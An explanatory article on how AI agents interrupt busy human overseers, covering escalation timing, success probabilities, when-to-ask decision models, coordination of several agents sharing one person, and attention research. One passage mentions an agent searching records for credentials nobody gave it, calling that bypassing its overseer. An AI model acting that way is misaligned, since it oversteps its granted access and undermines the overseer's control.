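# How AI agents can reliably interrupt the people who oversee them

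## The path of a request from an agent to a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages and calling on other software, usually over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines agents by the tools that let them act. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, stresses goals instead, and contrasts an agent, which works out its steps as it goes, with an ordinary program, which follows steps a programmer wrote in advance. Together, these definitions help explain why agents need supervision. An agent may reach a step that nobody foresaw, and its tools allow it to take that step. Some of those steps call for a decision from someone who is often busy with something else.

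Suppose that shortly after noon, an engineer at an online shop sets a coding agent (an agent that writes and runs software) to work reorganising the customer database. At 2:10, the agent reaches a command that merges duplicate customer accounts and deletes the originals. The shop keeps no other copy, so nobody can undo the merge. Some of the supposed duplicates share a surname and an address, and the agent can't tell from the data whether they belong to one customer or to a father and son. The engineer would know, but she is in a meeting with her notifications muted. The shop allows changes like this one only until 3:00, when the evening's orders start to come in.

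The engineer is the agent's *overseer*, the person who is responsible for its work and can approve, correct or stop it. A request from the agent for her decision is an *escalation*. The agent sends it through an *escalation channel*, such as a prompt on her screen, a chat message, a push notification or a phone call. A *blocking request* halts the agent until she answers, while a *non-blocking request* lets it continue with other work, such as writing tests for the new database.

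The *response deadline* is the time by which her decision must arrive to change the outcome. Here that is 3:00, or slightly earlier, since the command takes a while to run. The deadline also depends on what the agent does if it gets no answer. If its instructions were to go ahead at 2:20 unless someone objected, she would have ten minutes to stop it, regardless of the shop's timetable.

Requests like the database merge, where a missing or careless answer does the most harm, are a small part of what agents do. Anthropic used Claude to classify about a million individual actions by agents and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. It also studied why Claude Code, its coding agent, stops work on its own. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting.

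### The stages and the time they take

Eight things have to happen after the merge comes up before the agent can act on an answer. The case and the times below are made up.

| Stage | In the example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the need | The agent identifies the merge as irreversible and the data as ambiguous | 1 minute |
| Sending | The agent writes the request and selects a channel | 1 minute |
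| Delivery | The engineer's phone receives a push notification | A few seconds |
| Noticing | She glances at her phone and sees it | 25 minutes |
| Turning to it | She waits for a colleague to finish speaking, then opens the request | 6 minutes |
| Understanding | She works out which accounts the merge would affect | 8 minutes |
| Deciding | She approves the merge but excludes accounts that may belong to families | 3 minutes |
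| Returning the answer | Her reply reaches the agent, which resumes work | 1 minute |

The time condition is that the sum of the stage times must not exceed the time available before the response deadline:

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*₈ ≤ *T*

*T* is 50 minutes here, from 2:10 to 3:00, and the stages take about 45, so the engineer decides with about five minutes to spare. If she had looked at her phone ten minutes later, the same decision would have come too late to be useful.

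Averages can mislead here. Suppose she checks her phone after 10 minutes on half of such afternoons and after 40 on the other half. The average wait is still 25 minutes and the average total is still 45, but on the slower afternoons the total is an hour, so she misses the deadline half the time. An agent's designer needs to know how often the total exceeds *T*, which depends on the spread of the slowest stage as much as on its average.

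*T* can also grow. If the agent had spotted the merge while planning the job at 12:15, the engineer would have had two and three-quarter hours, part of that time before her meeting. Many jobs have no sharp deadline. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build agents for real use. Fifteen of the teams' systems could run in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. Only five had to respond in real time, including agents that hold spoken conversations. These figures describe how long users will wait for an agent, not how long an agent can wait for its overseer, but they suggest that plenty of work can tolerate some delay.

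### The chance that a request succeeds

A request can fail at any stage even when there is enough time. The phone may be out of range. The engineer may see the notification, take it for routine and leave it, or she may open it, misread it and approve the merge as it stands. The probability that the whole chain works is the probability that the first stage works, multiplied by the probability that each later stage works given that all the earlier ones did.

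Take four of these probabilities for a request that the agent has already sent. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment:

- the device delivers the request: 0.99
- the overseer notices it in time, given delivery: 0.7
- she opens it in time to answer, given that she noticed it: 0.8
- she makes a sound decision, given that she opened it: 0.6

0.99 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.33

So a request that looks quite likely to succeed at every stage ends in a sound decision about one time in three. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the stages are not independent, as long as each probability describes the people who reach that stage, in the circumstances they are actually in. If testers found that 60% of engineers judge such a request correctly at their desks, that figure would not apply to someone reading it under the table in a meeting.

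The other two-thirds of cases fail in two different ways. The first three numbers alone multiply to about 0.55. Assuming that everyone who opens the request also answers it, this is the overseer's *reachability*, the probability that a suitable person notices and answers before the deadline. In the remaining 45% of cases, no answer comes. The agent waits if the request is blocking, and the shop misses its slot. In a further 22% of cases, an answer comes but it is a bad one. For an irreversible change, this can easily be worse than no answer, because a mistaken yes deletes the accounts and leaves a record that a human approved the deletion.

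The same arithmetic shows that better delivery barely helps. Raising one stage's probability to 1 divides the overall success rate by that stage's old probability. Delivery already succeeds 99% of the time, so a flawless network would raise the overall rate only from 33.3% to 33.6%. If the overseer noticed every delivered request in time, the rate would be 47.5%. If every request she opened led to a sound decision, it would be 55%. No single repair would bring the overall rate close to 100%. To reach even 90%, four equally reliable stages would each have to work about 97.4% of the time.

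All this depends on reliable delivery, which the designer may not have. Inventive HQ, a company that publishes guides to developer tools, warns that Focus modes on iPhones and battery-saving settings on Android phones may delay or suppress push alerts. If half the alerts never arrived, fixing delivery would double the success rate. A muted phone may also receive a message without showing it to its owner. A designer who counts such messages as delivered will see a 99% delivery rate on the dashboard, and the losses will appear as failures to notice.

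The limited evidence suggests that the later stages are the ones to worry about. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. The signals these developers missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, both of which needed immediate intervention. They would return to a session and find that it had been stuck on a question. A display can help developers notice these signals. The researchers built a dashboard on which a card turns yellow and blinks when an agent needs input, combined it with planning and logging tools, and tested the full set with 16 developers. The developers completed short coding tickets at a 63% higher rate with the tools than without them, but they did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. A modest improvement could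 have gone undetected with only 16 people, but this pattern is what we would expect from the multiplication if the tools improved noticing but barely changed judgement.

Failures of judgement are harder to see from outside. In the experiment behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose code could contain silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a good deal. An engineer who answers promptly and feels sure may still be among the 22%.

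*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds that the overseer needs the authority and skill to intervene, some willingness to take responsibility and a correct understanding of the situation. People who share oversight also have to coordinate. If only the database team may authorise a merge, the engineer can notice, open and understand the request but still lack the authority to approve it.

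The figure of 0.33 covers only requests that the agent has sent, so an agent that sometimes fails to recognise the need for one does worse. The probabilities behind the figure also change with the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) criticises safeguards that treat the human reviewer as a fixed and reliable check, because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. An overseer who notices 70% of requests at five a day should not be expected to notice 70% at five hundred.

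### How people supervise agents in late 2026

The engineer's situation would have been unusual not long ago. When Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2025, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. At that pace, the overseer is more or less present throughout. Long unattended stretches were also rare in Claude Code, where Anthropic found that the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the duration of the longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

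By November 2026, a single developer could leave agents to work through the night. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a 14.6-hour run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another. Another agent acted as manager and approved each plan, so the human no longer had to.

People also run agents side by side. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed most often ran three sessions at once, though the researchers had looked within their own research organisation for people who work this way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by six to one in August 2026, and calls human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,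 2026) reports from the same study that Claude sessions spent 80% of their elapsed time waiting for human input, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. The engineer in her meeting is therefore a fairly typical overseer, at least at a company that uses agents more heavily than almost any other.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that sits idle while waiting for an answer about layout does little harm. The 80% is a share of session time, and a few very long waits could produce it as easily as many short ones. A separate count of missed deadlines would be needed to learn how often the waiting does harm.

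Many overseers have stopped approving each step. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That strategy relies on somebody watching, and in a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of software practitioners reported that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, while 25.2% felt that their attention was limited or had declined over time.

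An agent's request can now reach people away from their desks. Anthropic documents a feature called Remote Control, through which Claude Code can send a push notification to the user's phone when it needs a decision, and the user can answer from there. The agent keeps running on the user's computer, so the computer has to stay on. If an engineer's laptop goes to sleep on her way into a meeting, the agent can neither send her a request nor receive her answer.

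### Interruption research

In the worked example, 42 of the 45 minutes pass between the notification's arrival and the engineer's decision. Improving networks or the agent's software would not directly shorten this delay. It is the subject of interruption research, a branch of human factors psychology (the study of how people perform with tools and machines) that examines what happens when one task interrupts another.

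Researchers usually define an interruption as suspending a task before it is complete, with the intention of returning to it. Leaving a data-entry form to read an email is an interruption, but talking on the phone while driving is not, because the driving continues. The engineer's case also fits the definition, since the database request interrupts her primary task, the meeting, and she will have to find her way back into the discussion afterwards.

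Research on interruptions goes back to the 1920s, when Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina studied how people remember and resume unfinished tasks. In the 1940s Paul Fitts and Richard Jones identified interruptions as one cause of pilots' errors, and later researchers studied hospitals, cars and office email. Much of this research measures how long people take to resume the original task and how many mistakes they make when they do. For an agent's overseer, the interrupting task matters at least as much, because the engineer can catch up on the meeting from a colleague's notes but cannot recover the deleted accounts.

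## When an agent should ask, and how several agents share one person

The agent working on the shop's database could merge the accounts without asking, or leave them alone for the day. Asking only makes sense if it beats both. The usual rule is that an agent should ask when the expected gain from an answer (*G*) exceeds the cost of interrupting the person (*I*) plus the cost of the delay (*D*):

*G* > *I* + *D*

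Suppose that going ahead with the merge has a one in ten chance of deleting accounts the shop needs, which would cost $10,000. The expected loss is $1,000. A prompt, correct answer from the engineer would remove that loss, so *G* is $1,000. If interrupting her meeting costs $20 and the wait costs another $30, the agent should ask.

But the engineer is in a meeting, and she may not answer promptly or soundly. Suppose again that a request leads to a sound decision 33% of the time, to a careless yes 22% of the time and to silence 45% of the time. If silence means that the shop misses its slot and loses $500, the expected cost of asking (ignoring the small cost of the wait when she does reply) is

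$20 + 0.22 × $1,000 + 0.45 × $500 = $465

This is far less than the $1,000 for going ahead without asking, but only slightly less than the $500 for leaving the merge until the next day. If a missed slot cost only $200, asking now would cost $330 and waiting $200. The agent should then save its question until the engineer is back at her desk, assuming she would answer correctly there. If a designer calculates *G* as though every answer will be good, the agent will ask at bad moments.

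This approach predates today's agents. In 1999 Eric Horvitz argued that in mixed-initiative systems, where either the person or the software can take the lead, the software should use decision theory to weigh acting by itself against engaging the user. In 2002 Paul Scerri and colleagues studied cases where the person's response time is unknown. In their model, an agent can hand over control and later revise that choice, and the calculation accounts for how the wait affects the rest of the team. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) builds on this work. Its agents can look for the answer themselves, and several of them compete for the same person.

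### Searching before asking

Some questions are already answered in a project's records. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that have both stopped to ask the same developer something. One needs to know which time zone to use for a daily sales report. The other is writing a checkout and needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The project's tests or past issues might answer either question, in which case the agent doesn't need to ask.

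Their mathematical model divides time into periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while the question is pending. The agent withdraws the question if a search succeeds before the person gets to it. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability *a* and answers at most one question per period.

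The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and let α be the probability that a single search finds the answer if it is there. After *k* failed searches, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next one succeeds:

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

The top of the fraction is the probability that the answer exists, that *k* searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The bottom is the probability of *k* failures for any reason, including the possibility that there was nothing to find. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the numbers fall like this:

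| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records hold the answer | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |

Suppose the agent has already asked, has no other work, and the person is away. Another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where *c* is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's time in answering and *w* the cost of each period of delay. A successful search saves the person the trouble of answering, and it saves the agent an expected wait of 1/*a* periods. If η and *w* are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and a search costs 0.1, the bracket comes to 3, so the agent should search as long as its chance of success is above about 3.3%. It stops after the fifth failure.

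How long an agent should search before asking depends on the cost of notifying the person. With the same numbers, Wang and colleagues find that the agent should ask at once if a notification costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. Six is one more search than the agent would make with a question already pending, because a successful search can avoid the notification cost only if the agent hasn't yet asked.

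### Asking early

An agent that still has other work to do isn't stuck, so we might expect it to put off its question. Wang and colleagues prove that it can do better to ask sooner. In their illustration, a notification, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. One search is now enough to settle whether the records contain the answer, and the chance that they do is 50%. The expected costs under these rules are:

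| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent with no other work searches first, the search and the period it takes add 1.1 to its total. Half the time, the search settles the question. Otherwise, notifying the person adds 1, the expected wait adds 2 and the answer adds 1, so the expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. Asking first gives a higher total because it includes the notification even when a search would have made it unnecessary.

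A unit of remaining work adds an average of 0.50 periods if the agent searches first, but only 0.25 if it asks first, because it can then do the work while the person is answering. An agent that asks first needs an extra period only when the person is away and its search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. The remaining work therefore makes asking first the better choice instead of searching first, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

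The saving here is only about 1.4%, and with these costs the choice changes only if *p* lies between 0.42 and 0.525. The effect on the person seems to hold more widely. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an additional unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. The option to withdraw a question lowered the agent's costs in every setting, but in 19% to 40% of them it also led to more answers from the person, because an agent that can withdraw a question has less reason to delay asking it. A team that judges its agents by how seldom they ask could therefore prefer the worse ones.

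This gives the shop's agent another reason to raise the merge at 12:15, besides the extra time before the deadline. At that point it still has plenty of other work to do while it waits for the engineer's answer.

### Why the agents can't be ranked one by one

When several agents have questions waiting, one option is to score each question, perhaps by urgency, and have the person answer the highest-scoring one. This works when no agent can find its own answer and none has other work. The person should then take the questions in descending order of how much harm each period of delay does, a result that goes back to a scheduling rule from 1956. Once agents can search for answers themselves, however, no score based on each task alone is always right.

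Wang and colleagues prove this with three tasks, which we can think of as purchases. Purchase A is urgent: each period of delay costs 4, and there is a 75% chance that a search will find the missing requirement. Purchase B costs 1 per period, with a 10% chance. Purchase C costs 0.5 per period, and only the manager knows the answer. The manager is always available, but can take only one question at a time. The expected total costs are:

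| Waiting purchases | Manager answers A first | Manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A, the urgent one, while B's agent searches. That search will probably fail, but waiting does B little harm. When C arrives, she should answer B first instead. If she answers A, then B and C will probably both still need her, one after the other. If she answers B while A's agent searches, that agent will probably resolve A without her, and she can go straight to C. A score based on each purchase alone can't rank A above B in the first row and B above A in the second, because nothing about A or B has changed.

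This complicates the design of any system in which each agent decides for itself how urgently to interrupt. An agent can know everything about its own task and still not know whether its question should come before other agents' questions.

### A price for shared attention

To find the best plan exactly, a computer would have to work through every combination of the tasks' possible states. In Wang and colleagues' model, a task with two units of work and room for five searches has up to 54 states, so four such tasks have up to 8.5 million combinations. Their alternative, the *Pairwise Coordination Policy* (PCP), computes exact solutions only for each task alone and for each pair of tasks sharing a person.

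Let *V*ᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task *i* if it had a person to itself, and *V*ᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of tasks *i* and *j* if they share one. The difference is the price the two tasks pay for sharing:

Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ

PCP estimates the future cost of the whole set by adding up all the *V*ᵢ and all the Δᵢⱼ. In each period it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The plan covers which question to submit, which one the person should answer, and what each agent should do meanwhile. Δᵢⱼ is easy to work out when neither task can avoid needing the person and neither has other work. Suppose the person is available half the time, and delay costs 4 per period for one task and 1 for the other. The task with the lower delay cost goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so Δᵢⱼ is 2 × 1 = 2.

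The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack an answer. When no search can succeed any more, Wang and colleagues prove that PCP costs at most twice the optimum. They also ran it on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, where they could compute the optimum and compare:

| Policy | Mean cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent decides as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% |
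| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

On average, costs were 18% lower with PCP than with always asking in order of urgency, 29% lower than with searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than with asking in random order. Coordination seems to account for only part of this reduction, since agents that weigh searching against asking sensibly but ignore one another come within 1.24% of the optimum (second row of the table). With three or four tasks, most of the benefit comes from having a good rule for each agent.

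Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows. In simulations, PCP's advantage over agents that ignore one another rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. PCP makes agents search more and ask less, because one agent's successful search also leaves the person free to help the others.

The researchers then gave the tasks to language-model agents, which had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. A script played the human. When the human was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, PCP cost 11.2% less on average than agents that ignored one another. It asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, compared with 4.0 for the others. The saving varied widely across the ten sets, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points, but the mathematical model predicted a similar average of 9.4%. When the human was always available,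 coordination saved little or nothing.

### Where real overseers differ

The model assumes that every answer is correct. That is a large assumption for an overseer like the engineer, who misjudges a good share of the requests she opens, and the result about asking early is sensitive to it. Asking first cost 3.55 and searching first 3.60, but asking first also raised the chance of a human answer from 50% to 75%. Suppose each human answer adds an expected cost from error of *e*, beyond the risk that a search turns up something wrong. Asking first then costs 3.55 + 0.75*e* and searching first 3.60 + 0.5*e*, so asking first loses its advantage once *e* exceeds 0.2, a fifth of the cost of one period's delay. The margin would be wider with other numbers, but human error always favours searching. The model also leaves out people's tendency to scrutinise each request less as requests multiply, which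 favours searching too.

Records can be wrong too. A search might turn up an old delivery limit that somebody changed last month. In the trial with language models, the agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the answer. But the researchers had designed the documents so that the right answer was recognisable, and they acknowledge that this doesn't test the assumption in general.

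The model also draws availability independently in each period. If periods last ten minutes and an engineer is available half the time, the chance that she is away for six periods in a row is 1 in 64 under the model. But if she has just walked into an hour-long meeting, she is almost certain to be away for all six. The model does not capture this difference, because her average availability over the day could be the same in both cases.

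People who are away for long stretches also tend to come back for long stretches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person may check in, answer several questions at once and stay for a while. The agents should have their questions ready when she arrives, and an agent with a ten-second question has less reason to hold back because she is already there. The limit of one answer per period overstates the drawbacks of sharing one person in such a session.

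PCP also needs the probabilities in advance. When the researchers gave it wrong ones, its mean cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case it was 10.3% above. When the system underestimated the person's availability, agents that ignored one another did slightly better than PCP. That error seems quite likely in practice. Someone who ignores three trivial questions may still be ready to answer a serious one, but a system that learns availability from past replies would count her as unavailable.

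Perhaps the biggest omission is that the agents never guess. A coding agent that doesn't know which time zone to use can pick one, make a note of it and change it later. Anthropic judged few actions irreversible, so a guess that someone can correct will often take less effort than a search or a question. Guessing doesn't help with the merge, because nobody could restore the accounts if the agent guessed wrong.

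### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In a February 2026 study of 500,000 sampled Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that the gap widened as tasks became more complex. On the most complex goals, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that reviewed the study.

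Besides the choices and approvals already described, 21% of Claude's stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access. Requests for credentials or access should go straight to a person. A password might well be in the records, but an agent that searches for one nobody gave it is bypassing its overseer, even if the search saves her time.

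People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of these must have supplied information that Claude should have asked for, and others will have corrected mistakes it had no reason to suspect, but the category doesn't separate the two. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

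People have also needed to step in less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In earlier research on its engineers, Anthropic reported that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 over six months.

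We can't tell from these figures whether Claude asks at the right moments, because an agent could ask in 16% of turns and still choose the wrong ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong points, and that a feature called Plan Mode may affect the numbers. Claude also did the classifying. To judge an agent's timing, we would need to count both the unnecessary questions it asked and the necessary ones it didn't ask. A missing question goes undetected unless someone notices the damage.

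Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, came closer by studying when people step in. They recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks, half of them standard and half chosen by the participants. People took over to correct mistakes, to get the agent out of a loop or past an awkward menu, and to enforce preferences they had never stated. Some hadn't thought to name a brand of toothpaste until they watched the agent choosing one. An agent can't always detect such missing preferences, because the instruction looks complete even to the person who wrote it.

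The researchers then trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. Their models did 61.4% to 63.4% better than untrained versions, and people who tried web agents equipped with them rated the agents 36.8% more useful. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such predictions, because users stepped in at roughly one step in eight, so a model that never asked anything would be right about 87% of the time. The researchers therefore also use a score for timing, which penalises false alarms by the square of their distance from the true moment. But this score can also favour agents that never ask. By the researchers' formula, such an agent scores about 0.68 out of 1, while an agent that asks at exactly the right step, after one false alarm three steps earlier, scores about 0.42. That ranking may be fair when the agent misses a preference about toothpaste,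 but it would be the wrong way round when the agent fails to ask about a deletion.

A deeper problem with learning from interventions is that the model learns when an attentive person steps in, which isn't the same as when someone should, because the participants worked alongside the agent and could see what it was doing. If one of them missed a mistake, the data would record that step as one where no question was needed. The researchers also left out the users who hardly ever intervened, who are probably most like an engineer in a meeting.

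People also differed in style. Some intervened often and late, while others stepped in early, fixed one thing and handed control back. Guo and colleagues trained separate models for different styles, which seems sensible for matters of preference. It is less clear that an agent should ask fewer questions about irreversible actions just because its overseer rarely interferes.

### The load on one person

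In the study of Anthropic's workforce, agents multiplied faster than the people who answer them. The study's best-known figure is six agent hours for every employee hour in August 2026. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the agent hours cover only interactive sessions that employees started themselves. The count includes the hours of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do parts of its job, and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week. If people at Anthropic actually worked 50, the ratio would be 4.8 to one.

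The ratio measures how much work agents do under each person, and the number of requests could be growing faster or slower than the amount of work. An agent with five subagents can quickly accumulate six agent hours but may have only one question for its overseer. In the company's research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one.

The share of time that agents spend waiting is a more direct sign of strain, but accounts of it differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives it as 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, but the same article's summary line gives 80% of session *delays*, which is a different quantity. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, describes it as the part of an interactive session that the agent spends idle, waiting for a person, and PyTorchKR also treats it as a share of interactive session time. The figure is therefore more likely to be a share of session time. It is unclear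 whether it includes nights and weekends. PyTorchKR's table of the study's measures gives the 30-minute cut-off for agent hours but has no entry for the idle figure.

This matters because two different situations would produce the same 80%. In the first, ten agents each work for ten minutes and then need five minutes of one person's attention. She needs at least 50 minutes to get round all ten and never has a free moment. Each agent therefore works for ten minutes in every 50 and spends the other 40, or 80% of its time, waiting or getting its answer. In the second, a single agent works for ten minutes and then waits 40 for someone who isn't overloaded but is at lunch.

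The two cases need different remedies. In the first, a louder alert wouldn't help, because the person is already answering as fast as she can. Adding agents wouldn't help either. With these numbers, she can keep three agents fully busy, since each needs five minutes of her time in every 15, and a fourth would lengthen the queue without increasing output. She needs fewer questions, or questions she can answer faster. In the second case there is no queue, and the agent needs a better way to reach her or something useful to do until she returns. If the 80% includes sessions that people left open overnight, even the second description overstates the problem.

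A queue does less harm if the important questions go first, but someone has to know which ones they are. PCP assumes that the harm from delaying each task is already known, and agents don't seem to supply this information reliably. Hochstein highlights a complaint from an engineer in the study, who compares agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Hochstein connects this with an older argument from Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues that an automated team member needs some idea of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without that, an agent can't tell when its question is worth the engineer's attention.

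Some employees have responded by building an agent that triages other agents' requests. In principle this is the central coordinator that Wang and colleagues call for, because it can see the whole queue. But it has to judge urgency from what the other agents report. If they describe every request as an emergency, the triage agent must investigate each one itself or leave the person to sort them.

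People also can't check for themselves by reading everything. The study calculates that, at 250 words a minute, an employee would need 12 hours to read a week of agent output in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The finance figure is more than a working week, and the engineering figure is more than the 168 hours in a whole week. These employees have to rely on their agents, or on other software, to bring the right things to their attention.

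The study calls the work of managing agents "meta-work" and reports that its share rose from 10% to 22%. According to PyTorchKR, an automatic classifier read a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries and picked out those about managing agents instead of the job itself. These included planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and writing reusable instructions for Claude. The 22% is therefore a share of conversations with Claude, each of which might take two minutes or two hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relaying a Guardian article, presents it as a share of employees' time, which the classifier did not measure.

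Outside researchers quoted in the Guardian also questioned the motives and framing of the study, which Anthropic published when it was expected to list on the stock market within weeks. The company released only aggregated figures, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Even so, we would expect meta-work to rise when people can no longer answer their agents one at a time. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

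## Which signals a busy person notices

In the example of the database merge, the notification reaches the engineer's phone within seconds, but she doesn't see it for 25 minutes, partly because her phone is muted. People also miss bright or loud signals that they could easily see or hear. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, such as a warning light coming on or another aircraft straying onto the runway. On average, the pilots missed 32% of these events. Surprise can also slow a pilot's diagnosis and response, but noticing can fail altogether.

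Most of the evidence on which signals people notice comes from studies of pilots, drivers and phone users. Nobody in the experiments below was supervising an AI agent, so applying the results to the engineer means assuming that her attention in a meeting works much like a pilot's during a landing approach.

### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of where people look when several things compete for their attention. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots and other operators. The formula is

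*P*(A) = *s*·S − *ef*·EF + *ex*·EX + *v*·V

*P*(A) is the estimated probability that the person attends to area A, which might be a dial, a window or a phone. The capital letters on the right stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are the weights given to each property.

- **Salience (S)** is how strongly an event stands out. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing.
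- **Effort (EF)** is the work of looking there. They divide the angle between the person's current view and the new area by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often the person expects something to change there. The possible scores are 0 (none), 0.33 (low), 0.67 (moderate) and 1 (high).
- **Value (V)** is how much the area matters to the person's tasks. They multiply the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it, then add up the results.

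Effort is the only term that makes a glance less likely. *Expectancy or Salience?*, a replication of a classic experiment on watching dials, illustrates its effect. People matched their glances to the speed of the dials more closely when the fastest dials were in the middle of the display rather than at the edges.

Wickens and colleagues report that the model accounted for over 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at each area in three studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

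### Three channels for the engineer

Suppose the engineer is watching a colleague present. Her laptop is open at 45 degrees to her line of sight, with the agent's terminal visible, and her phone lies on the table at 72 degrees. She has muted her chat app, so a new message changes nothing she can see, but an incoming call still makes the phone buzz and light up repeatedly. Following the meeting has an importance of 0.7 to her, and supervising the agent has an importance of 0.3. With these illustrative inputs and every weight set to 1, the three channels score as follows.

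| Channel | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal prompt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Muted chat message | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Phone call | 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 | 3.50 |

The terminal and the call are relevant only to the agent's work. Chat gets a higher value because colleagues also use it to send her things about the meeting. It has the highest expectancy because new messages arrive there all day, whereas hardly anyone phones her.

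The call scores far higher than the other two, but only because of its salience. If the engineer muted calls too, its score would drop to −0.50, the lowest of the three. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* describes a version of the model that leaves out salience and effort, so that only the person's knowledge determines where she looks. In that version the order reverses, with chat at 1.43, the terminal at 0.63 and the call at 0.30. This is roughly the engineer's situation once she has silenced everything. Nothing draws her attention to the agent's request, so she finds it when she next checks her phone out of habit.

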